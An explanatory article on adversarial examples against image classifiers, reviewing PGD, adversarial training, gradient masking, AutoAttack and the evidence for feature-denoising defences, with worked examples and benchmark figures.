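# Judging defences against adversarial examples by the quality of their hidden features

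## How adversarial examples change a network's internal features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, programs that assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed hundreds of defences. Some act on the network's hidden features, the intermediate values it computes between the pixels and the answer. Designers of these defences often support them with pictures or measurements meant to show that a defended network's features still pick out the dog or the clock in an attacked image. The value of that evidence depends on what an attack does inside a network and on how researchers measure robustness.

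### Layers, channels and feature maps

A classifier receives an image $x$ as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write $f^j$ for layer $j$ and $f^{1 \ldots j}$ for the first $j$ layers together, so $f^{1 \ldots j}(x)$ denotes the features of $x$ at depth $j$.

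Many of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of learned filters. Each filter slides across the grid and computes a weighted sum at every position, producing a new grid of values, or activations, called a feature map. A filter together with its map is a channel, and a layer in the middle of a standard network may have hundreds of them. One channel might have large activations wherever the image contains a curved edge, and another wherever there is something like fur.

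Near the end, a typical network averages each map down to a single number. These numbers form a vector $h$, the output of the penultimate layer. The final layer is linear. It computes $z = Wh + b$, which gives one score (a "logit") per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

### What counts as a small change

Let $y$ be the true class of $x$. An attacked image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the network puts it in the wrong class and if it lies close to the original:

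$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The images that satisfy this condition form a "norm ball" around $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual choice, the budget caps the change to each colour value separately. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker shift each value by up to 8 levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses that budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same.

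An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker's goal, budget and knowledge together make up the threat model. A defence claim needs a threat model because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues, without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim.

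The attack budget limits changes to the pixels, but Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that it does not limit changes to the features, and that the disturbance grows as the image passes through the network. For example, a unit might add up 1,000 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and each input might shift by 8/255, about 0.031. If the signs of the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and the unit's value typically moves by about 0.1. If each shift has the same sign as its weight, the value moves by 3.1. An attack searches for shifts that line up in this way through all the layers at once.

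### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The usual one is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

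$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The attack starts from a random point inside the norm ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, keeps only the sign, and moves each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the ball. Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and the budget is 8, so that the permitted range runs from 112 to 128. A random start might put it at 125. Two upward steps of size 2 take it to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. A targeted attack works the same way, except that it lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the true one. The older fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ and stops.

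Adversarial training builds this attack into the training of the network. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the quality of the approximation affects how robust the network becomes. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network overfitted to FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD. With seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 50.0% under the same seven-step attack and 45.8% under twenty steps. The same architecture reaches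 95.2% on clean images after normal training.

Nearly every strong defence is still based on adversarial training, which still lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with normally trained ones. The adversarially trained models averaged 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack, and their clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of normally trained networks with the same or a similar architecture. The best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

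### Robust accuracy and attack success

Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute it for a large network; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Papers instead report accuracy under a particular attack. This is an upper bound, because a better search may find a change that causes an error on an image where twenty steps of PGD found none.

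The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly and an attacker perturbs all ten, once without a target and once with a target class for each image.

| After the attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the true class | 3 | 3 |
| In the attacker's target class | no target | 2 |
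| In some other wrong class | 7 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Attack success rate | 70% | 20% |

The attack's success rate and the network's accuracy add up to 100% only in the untargeted case. In the targeted case, the success rate was 20% but accuracy was far below 80%, because the network put five images in a class that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's target.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports both the attack's success rate and the network's accuracy for a defence that trains a network to produce similar logits for a clean image and its attacked copy. The defence's designers had claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attack with a budget of 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, whereas the designers' evaluation code used 20 by default. The network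 assigned 98.6% of the attacked images to the target class, 0.6% to the correct class and about 0.8% to other classes. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The designers replied that their 27.9% figure came from other models, which they had not released.

Making a network predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so targeted attacks are a stricter test of an attack but an easier test of a defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that attack papers therefore tend to use targeted attacks and defence papers tend not to. Xie and colleagues are one exception. They attacked their own defence with random targets and counted an image as correct whenever the network gave the true class, so they measured accuracy under the easier test for a defender.

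### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence exists, and might compute perturbations against an ordinary network. The defender then feeds those images to the defended network. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and defence, and can compute gradients through the whole model, including the defence. An adaptive attacker has the same access and also designs the attack around the particular defence, for instance by choosing a loss that the defence does not flatten. For a feature-level defence, oblivious and white-box attacks differ greatly, because the oblivious attacker's perturbation disturbs the features of a different network, whereas a white-box attacker can search for changes that still work on the altered features.

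PGD can fail even with white-box access, because it depends on informative gradients. A defence can spoil those gradients without making the network any harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. The same thing can happen without a defence. If every logit is multiplied by 1,000, no prediction changes, but the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition. Its gradient was zero for almost every colour value, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

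Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also list symptoms of masking:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one
- an attack without gradients beats one with them
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images
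- random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack or a variant that needs slightly more compute gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 models. AutoAttack is still the usual benchmark. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new feature-level defence, reports AutoAttack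 results beside FGSM and PGD.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a recent feature-level defence shows why passing it isn't enough. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) records the mean of each channel's activations over the training set, then replaces any activation close to that mean with the mean itself. Adding this step to the best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the step's output is constant for activations close to the mean, so its gradient there is zero. RobustBench also lists a result from an adapted attack that leaves the defence in place but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. Accuracy under that attack is 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the defence. A second network has an accuracy of 71.07% without the defence. With it, accuracy is 72.08%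 under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the adapted attack.

An evaluation described as adaptive may still be inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They concluded that such attacks could not be automated because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) weakens that conclusion somewhat. AI agents attempted the attacks unaided, and the strongest combination broke 87% of textbook-style defences and 37% of real ones.

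### Three meanings of "semantically meaningful"

When the designers of a defence call features meaningful, they may have any of three properties in mind.

*Location* means that a channel activates strongly on the object and not on the background. Xie and colleagues use the word "meaningful" this way. On a clean photograph of a digital clock, the feature map they show is active mainly on the informative content. On the attacked copy, which the network labels "space heater", it is also active in irrelevant regions. Researchers usually judge location by looking at the map. This test is limited if the network averages each map before the final layer, because a map concentrated on the clock and a map scattered over the wall then contribute the same to the logits if their averages match.

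*Stability* means that the features of the attacked image stay near those of the clean one, so that the distance between $f^{1 \ldots j}(x')$ and $f^{1 \ldots j}(x)$ is small. Distances are easier to compare than pictures, but the direction of the movement matters as well as its length. Suppose the penultimate layer has two features, the logit for "dog" equals the first, and the logit for "cat" equals the second. The network classifies a clean image with features (2.0, 1.8) as a dog by a margin of 0.2. Moving the features to (1.85, 1.95), a distance of about 0.2, changes the classification to cat, while moving them to (7.0, 6.8), more than thirty times as far, leaves it as dog by the same margin.

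*Class information* means that the features still predict the true class, and how much of it is found depends on which classifier makes the prediction. If the network's own final layer makes it, class information in the penultimate layer is the same as the network's accuracy. A new classifier trained on the features of attacked images can give a very different result. For example, an attack might push every dog image into a region of feature space that no clean image occupies and that the original final layer assigns to "cat". The new classifier can learn that this region means "dog" and classify all of those images correctly, while the network gets every one wrong.

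## Feature denoising: the case from noisy feature maps

The clearest argument for judging a defence by where its features are active comes from Xie and colleagues. They noticed that attacked images produce stray activity across a classifier's feature maps, and they built filters into their networks to remove it. One of these networks won a public competition in 2018, and another doubled the best earlier accuracy on ImageNet under the same kind of attack. Most of that improvement came from adversarial training, though. The filters added about three percentage points, and they made a smaller difference or none in a later test with untargeted attacks.

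### The argument

Xie and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, which they had trained on clean ImageNet photographs. They attacked it with PGD at a budget of 16/255 and compared the map of a single channel for the clean image and for the attacked one. The digital clock that the network labelled "space heater" was one such pair, and the others show the same extra activity in the background. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

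1. The budget limits how far an attacker can move each pixel, but nothing limits how far the features can move.
2. Each layer passes on the disturbance from the layer before and tends to enlarge it.
3. By the middle of the network, the disturbance appears as feature noise, that is, as activations where the image contains nothing relevant.
4. These false activations can overwhelm the ones that the real object produces, and the network then predicts the wrong class.
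5. A network that suppresses the false activations, and keeps its responses on the relevant content, should therefore be harder to fool.

The first step is true by definition, and one can measure the second. The fourth assumes that strong activations indicate semantic content at that place in the image. Xie and colleagues state this assumption and describe it as a common hypothesis. If it holds, strong activations over a bare wall are false evidence of an object.

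But the effect of an activation on the prediction also depends on its weights in later layers. Suppose an attack raises one feature from 0 to 5, with a weight of 0.1 in both the "clock" logit and the "heater" logit. Both logits rise by 0.5 and the prediction stays the same. Suppose the attack also raises a second feature from 0 to 0.3, with a weight of −2 for "clock" and +2 for "heater". That shifts the margin by 1.2 towards "heater". In a picture of the feature maps, the first change would look like serious noise and the second would be barely visible.

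The fifth step has a different difficulty, because adding a filter produces a new network, and a white-box attacker will attack that one even if feature noise causes the errors of an ordinary network. Earlier defences tried to remove the noise from the pixels before classification, and attackers got around them by approximating the gradient of the cleaning step. Xie and colleagues made their filters differentiable, so that PGD could follow the gradient through them, and trained and tested their networks against attacks that did so. The accuracy figures therefore come from attacks on the defended network, which makes them much better evidence than the pictures.

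### How the denoising block works

The filter that worked best is non-local means, a technique from image processing. An ordinary smoothing filter replaces each value with an average of its neighbours. Non-local means instead averages over the whole image and gives more weight to places that look similar. For a feature map, the formula is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_i, x_j) \, x_j$$

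Here $x_i$ is the list of all channel values at location $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all locations, $f$ measures how similar two locations are, and $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is a normalising factor. In what Xie and colleagues call the Gaussian version, the similarity is

$$f(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(\frac{\theta(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of channels, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are two linear transformations that the network learns. Dividing by the sum of all the similarities makes the weights add up to 1. A simpler version uses the plain dot product $x_i^T x_j$ as the similarity and divides by the number of locations. It needs no extra parameters.

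In a small example, a layer has two channels, one for clocks and one for wallpaper, and its feature map has four locations, one on a clock and three on the wall behind it. The clock location has features (4, 0) and each wall location has (0, 4). An attack creates a false clock activation of 1 at the third wall location, whose features become (1, 4). We assume that $\theta$ and $\phi$ leave the features unchanged, to keep the arithmetic short.

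To filter that third wall location, take the dot product of (1, 4) with the features of every location. The results are 4 for the clock, 16 for each of the other two wall locations, and 17 for the location itself. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$, exponentiating and normalising gives weights of about 0.00, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The weighted average of the clock channel is then 0.50, half the false activation. Doing the same for the other locations gives the third row of this table:

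| Values in the clock channel | Clock | Wall 1 | Wall 2 | Wall 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked image | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After non-local means | 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| After adding the input back | 8.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.50 |

The filtered map looks cleaner, because the highest value on the wall has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and the clock's activation is as strong as before. But the filter has also spread some of the false activation to the other two wall locations, and the average over the whole map has risen from 1.25 to 1.29. If the next step averages the map, as it does near the end of a typical network, the filter has removed none of the attack's effect on this channel.

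The last row of the table reflects the rest of the design. Xie and colleagues place the filter inside a "denoising block". A 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each location separately, processes the filtered map, and a residual connection adds the block's original input to the result. The block therefore outputs $x + Wy$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the filtered map and $W$ is the convolution. Xie and colleagues add the input back because any filter can remove useful signal along with noise, and the network can adjust the trade-off by learning $W$. The last row assumes the simplest case, in which $W$ leaves the filtered map unchanged. The false activation was a quarter of the clock's activation when it entered the block, an eighth after the filter, and nearly a fifth when it left.

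By default, Xie and colleagues put four such blocks in a network, one at the end of each main stage. They also tried three simpler filters in place of non-local means. A mean filter averages each 3×3 patch, a median filter takes the patch's middle value, and a bilateral filter is non-local means restricted to the patch.

### Results on ImageNet

Training used PGD with 30 steps of size 1, a budget of 16/255 and a random target class for every image. The network learned only from attacked images. This took a lot of compute for its time, with training the 152-layer baseline taking about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

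In their main test, Xie and colleagues attacked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, again with random targets and a budget of 16/255. They compared their results with the earlier 27.9% accuracy of adversarial logit pairing, the defence whose released model fell to 0.6% under Engstrom and colleagues' longer attack. The table gives percentage accuracy for that defence and the adversarially trained networks.

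| Network | Clean images | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | – | 27.9 | – | – |
| ResNet-101 | – | 49.7 | – | – |
| ResNet-152 | 62.32 | 52.5 | – | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.30 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |
| The same, without the 1×1 convolutions | – | 52.1 | 36.8 | – |

The ten-step attack is weak because its steps of 1.6 levels can move a colour value by only 16 levels in total, while the permitted range is 32 levels wide. A value that starts near one end by chance can't reach the other. With 2,000 steps, the denoising network's accuracy dropped by 13 points, although most of the drop had happened by step 100 and the attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The network's advantage over the baseline hardly changed, from 3.2 points after ten steps to 3.4 after 2,000. This counts against gradient masking as an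 explanation, at least for this kind of attack, because the gap should have closed as the attack ran longer if the blocks had merely slowed it down.

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses tested networks against 48 attacks submitted to the same contest. It allowed perturbations of up to 32/255 and counted an image only if a network classified all of its attacked versions correctly. An entry based on the method of Xie and colleagues, with a denoising block after every residual block of a different backbone, came first with 50.6%. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored less than 10%.

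The winning entry was less robust under white-box attack than a ResNet-152 with only four blocks. When Xie and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD at the smaller budget of 16/255, the entry's accuracy was 40.4%, five points below that of their ResNet-152. They had also trained the entry with slightly different settings, so this comparison doesn't show that the number of blocks caused the difference.

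### How much of the gain comes from denoising

The abstract of the 2018 paper compares the 55.7% accuracy of its method with 27.9% for logit pairing, a difference of 27.8 points. The ResNet-152 without denoising blocks accounts for 24.6 of those points, and the blocks add the other 3.2. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems differ in architecture and implementation as well as in the defence.

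The quality of the adversarial training mattered a great deal. According to Engstrom and colleagues, "Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 1.5% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet at this budget and offered logit pairing as a remedy. Xie and colleagues got 52.5% from ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-152, using many GPUs and 30-step attacks.

Adding denoising blocks also adds parameters, and a larger network might be more robust for that reason alone. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a "null" version, in which the block keeps its 1×1 convolution and residual connection but has no filter. It has the same number of parameters as the versions with mean, median or dot-product filtering, but it did worse than all of them under white-box attack. Adding four standard ResNet blocks helped, but less than any of the filters did. This is a good control, and it supports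 the claim that filtering itself contributes to robustness.

Denoising helped less generally in black-box tests, where only the non-local filters, which average over the whole image, made a difference. The attacks were the five best from the 2017 edition of the competition, with the same all-or-nothing rule and a budget of 32/255. The baseline classified 43.1% of the images correctly, the null version 44.1%, and the two non-local versions 46.2% and 46.4%. The mean, median and bilateral filters gave between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the null version, which has no filter. With a non-local block after every residual block, accuracy rose to 49.5%. The winner of the 2017 competition, which uses high-level features to guide the denoising of pixels, classified 0.04% correctly on the same test, so even here adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

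Filtering looks less useful when parts of the block are removed. Without the residual connection, training failed. Without the 1×1 convolution, the network adds the filtered map directly to the input, and its accuracy was 36.8% against a 100-step attack. The plain baseline, which has no filters, still had 39.2% against a 2,000-step attack. Adding four non-local filters in this way therefore made the network less robust than having none. Xie and colleagues conclude that denoising features is not enough by itself and that the network must combine the filtered features properly with the originals.

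Their results on clean images raise another doubt. Adding denoising blocks to a normally trained ResNet-152 changed its accuracy by only 0.17 points from a baseline of 78.91%. They took this as a sign that the blocks work as designed, reasoning that feature noise appears only under attack. But after adversarial training, the network with the blocks was also more accurate on clean images, at 65.30% compared with 62.32%. This 3.0-point advantage is nearly as large as the advantages of 3.2 and 3.4 points under attack.

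It is fairer to compare the networks by accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy. After a ten-step attack, the baseline kept 84.2% of its clean accuracy and the denoising network 85.3%. After 2,000 steps, the shares were 62.9% and 65.2%. The blocks still help, but much of their benefit looks like a general improvement in how well the network learned from attacked images. Non-local means also lets each location draw on information from the whole image, which could help a network for reasons unrelated to noise.

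### What the pictures can support

The published pictures of noisy and cleaned feature maps come from different networks. The noisy maps come from a ResNet-50 that Xie and colleagues trained on clean images, and the cleaned maps come from another ResNet-50 with denoising blocks, which they trained on attacked images. For the second network, they show the maps of attacked images immediately before and after the filter. The differences between the first network's maps and the second network's filtered maps combine the effects of the training, the blocks and the filter.

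The paper does not compare feature maps from an adversarially trained network without denoising blocks, for clean and attacked versions of the same image. That comparison is needed to separate the effect of the filters from that of adversarial training. If those maps were already fairly clean, one could not credit the filters with focusing the network on the object. The maps taken just before the filter are still noisy, but this does not establish that adversarial training alone leaves the noise in place, because this network learned all its layers together with the filters. Training therefore put less pressure on its earlier layers to produce clean maps than it would have without the filters.

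The pictures of the cleaned maps also show only an intermediate result, the $y$ of the formula. The next layer receives the block's output, $x + Wy$, which still includes the noisy map $x$. The convolution $W$ may strengthen the filtered map, weaken it, mix it with other channels or even subtract it.

A filter that averages similar locations in a feature map will make most maps look smoother, whether or not it improves accuracy. The network without the 1×1 convolutions used the same non-local means as the best one, but its accuracy after 100 steps was 8.7 points lower. Both networks might well have passed a test of whether their filters smoothed the maps.

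A measure of feature noise would let us check whether networks with less of it are more robust. Xie and colleagues looked for one and reported that the noise is easy to see but difficult to measure. Comparing two networks is especially hard because adding a block and retraining tends to change the size and distribution of every feature, so a value of 2 may be large in one network and ordinary in another. They still believed that the noisy appearance reflects something real about adversarial images. That seems right for the undefended ResNet-50, whose maps do change in the way they describe. It is a separate claim that a defended network is robust *because* its maps are cleaner. Their evidence for that is the three-point gain in accuracy, which is subject to the complications above.

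### Later tests with untargeted attacks

All the white-box results so far used random target classes, which is the easier test for a defence. A random target for a digital clock, chosen from a thousand classes, might be a goldfish or a school bus, whereas an untargeted attack can push the image towards the nearest wrong class, such as an analogue clock. Xie and colleagues support their protocol by citing Athalye and colleagues, who recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that this advice was for people demonstrating an attack, not defending a network.

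Engstrom and colleagues also object to targeted attacks during training, which logit pairing used as well. The min-max formula requires the most harmful change within the budget, but a change that favours a randomly picked class is often less harmful. A network trained this way has been trained on few attacks towards the nearest wrong class.

The untargeted figures come from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), which proposes a training method and compares it with the denoising network and with ordinary adversarial training. The method penalises a network when its loss is not close to linear around each training image. The untargeted attack raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one. All the ImageNet figures come from the same 1,000 images.

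| Budget and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255, with denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4/255, adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255, with denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

For the larger budget, the test used the published networks. The denoising network had kept 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 steps of targeted PGD, but it kept only 7.5% against an untargeted attack. Xie and colleagues had claimed robustness only to random targets, and the targeted attack in this later test still failed on 62% of the images, so the defence was not broken in the usual sense. But the original 42.6% greatly overestimates the network's accuracy when the attacker can choose any kind of attack.

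Denoising beats the baseline by 1.2 points at this budget, or 12 images out of 1,000, and trails it by 0.8 points at 4/255. Gaps that small are hard to tell from chance with a sample of this size. People with a competing method also re-created the networks for the smaller budget. They used a smoother activation function than the original and may not have tuned the denoising version as carefully as its designers would have. The results make a benefit of three points or more at 4/255 look unlikely, but they don't prove that the blocks do nothing.

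*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* also questions the budget of 16/255, at which untargeted attacks on these networks produced images with visible parts of other objects superimposed on the original. Once a person can see the change, it is less clear that the original label is the only correct answer, and low accuracy may reflect the test as much as the network. The paper's own method had 6.1% accuracy at that budget, against 47.0% at 4/255. In 2022, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* described untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the most common set-up for ImageNet. It also described them as harder to defend against than the targeted protocol in another 2019 paper by Xie and Yuille, who helped design feature denoising.

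The denoising network had a more favourable result in a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. Dong, Fu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on eight ImageNet models over a range of budgets, using 1,000 validation images. Feature denoising did best under white-box attack, which they attributed to its PGD-based adversarial training. The other models included logit pairing, several defences that compress or randomise the input, and an undefended network, but not a ResNet with the same adversarial training and without denoising blocks. The benchmark therefore confirms that the whole system was strong for its time, but doesn't show how much the blocks contributed. Dong and colleagues also found that the order of two defences can reverse when the budget or the number of attack steps changes, which is a reason for caution about a three-point lead at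 a single budget.

### ImageNet robustness in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on ImageNet under attack has risen a lot since then, mostly through larger networks, more data and better training recipes. In 2026, Bunzel counted 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Their accuracy averaged 46.69% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 73.12% on clean images. The clean average was 8.52 points below that of normally trained networks of the same architecture.

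The best of the 30 models had 62.12% accuracy under attack and 78.80% on clean images. It is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with the MeanSparse step added to its features. So a feature-level defence still tops this list, although on CIFAR-10 the gain from MeanSparse disappeared under an attack designed to account for the step.

Networks outside the list score higher. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter vision transformer on a dataset of more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. The senior author, Cihang Xie, was also the first author of the feature denoising paper, but this network has a plain architecture. To reduce computation, they began training with small images and two-step attacks, then finished with a short period of full-size images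 and three-step attacks.

Wang and colleagues also changed one thing at a time, measuring accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. A larger transformer raised accuracy from 52.5% to 54.7%. With the same length of training, replacing the ImageNet training set with a larger set of about 13 million images raised it to 56.1%, and training for longer raised it to 58.3%. With 400 million web images and a still longer schedule, the same transformer reached 62.2%. Each of the first three changes added less than the roughly three points that the denoising blocks added in 2018, but together they added 5.8.

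More recently, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. They too attribute the result to scale, through larger models and more synthetic images, and also to measures against a form of overfitting they noticed when the training loss began to oscillate.

Feature denoising arguably survived in transformers, which include several of the strongest networks. Their basic operation, self-attention, uses the same weighting as the Gaussian version of non-local means. The main difference is that the denoising filter averages the features themselves, while a transformer averages a learned transformation of them. Results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network without self-attention, make it hard to draw a conclusion. When Wang and colleagues trained both types on ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt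 beat a transformer by 54.2% to 52.5% under PGD. With 400 million additional images and larger versions of both, the transformer won by 62.2% to 58.5%. If self-attention helped mainly by filtering out feature noise, one would expect it to help at the smaller scale too.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report AutoAttack results for four strong networks of different types, all adversarially trained at 4/255. They tested on 1,000 images, whereas Wang and colleagues used 5,000, so small differences between the two sources mean little.

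| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
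| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

Reznik and colleagues asked whether such networks categorise images as people do. This bears on the argument from feature maps, but reasons from robustness to features. If robustness came from responding to the content that matters to people, very robust networks should agree with people about what an image contains, even when the image is unusual.

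To test this, they used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. One network might call a picture a lion while the other called it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested matched the human choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

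The design explains part of that result. The two networks give opposite answers on every picture, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. The informative findings are that people mostly agreed with each other and that none of the four networks consistently agreed with them. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share some of the distinctions that people make, but a network can hold up well under AutoAttack and still classify many images differently from people.

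## Before-and-after feature maps in later papers

Later designers of defences copied this kind of picture from the feature denoising paper, and also assumed that cleaner maps mean a more robust network. The usual figure has three panels: a tidy map for the clean image, a noisy map for the attacked image, and a map from the defended system that looks like the first. How much a reader can learn about robustness from such a figure depends mostly on which network the attacker targeted and how the designers chose the maps.

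### Super-resolution

A super-resolution network turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. A defence from 2019 puts one such network, EDSR, in front of an unmodified classifier, in the hope that redrawing the image will remove the attacker's changes. Its designers tested it in "gray-box" settings, where the attacker knows the classifier but not the step in front of it. In this kind of attack, called oblivious, the attacker does not design the perturbations to survive the enlargement.

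Two later results suggest that many adversarial perturbations would survive super-resolution. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reported that super-resolution networks, including EDSR, are highly vulnerable to attack, and that a targeted attack can change an image's content while the network enlarges it. In *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) sought to protect people's photos from automatic recognition. They computed perturbations for small images without attacking the super-resolution step or knowing which network would enlarge them. With FGSM and a budget of about 8/255, 95.8% of the enlarged images still fooled the classifier.

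Neither is a white-box test of the 2019 defence, which doesn't start from shrunken images. But pixel deflection, which also cleaned images before passing them to an unmodified classifier, is a discouraging precedent. Its accuracy fell to 0% once attackers took the cleaning step into account.

*Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to the defence and allows a direct comparison of feature maps with effectiveness. The method enlarges the image, shrinks it back, and then runs a diffusion model, which adds random noise and removes it. A figure in the paper shows several versions of one ImageNet photograph, with maps from an early layer (Conv2_2) of VGG-19, an older convolutional network. The attack used PGD on a ResNet-50, so the maps come from a network it did not target, and the perturbation was not optimised against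 either cleaning step.

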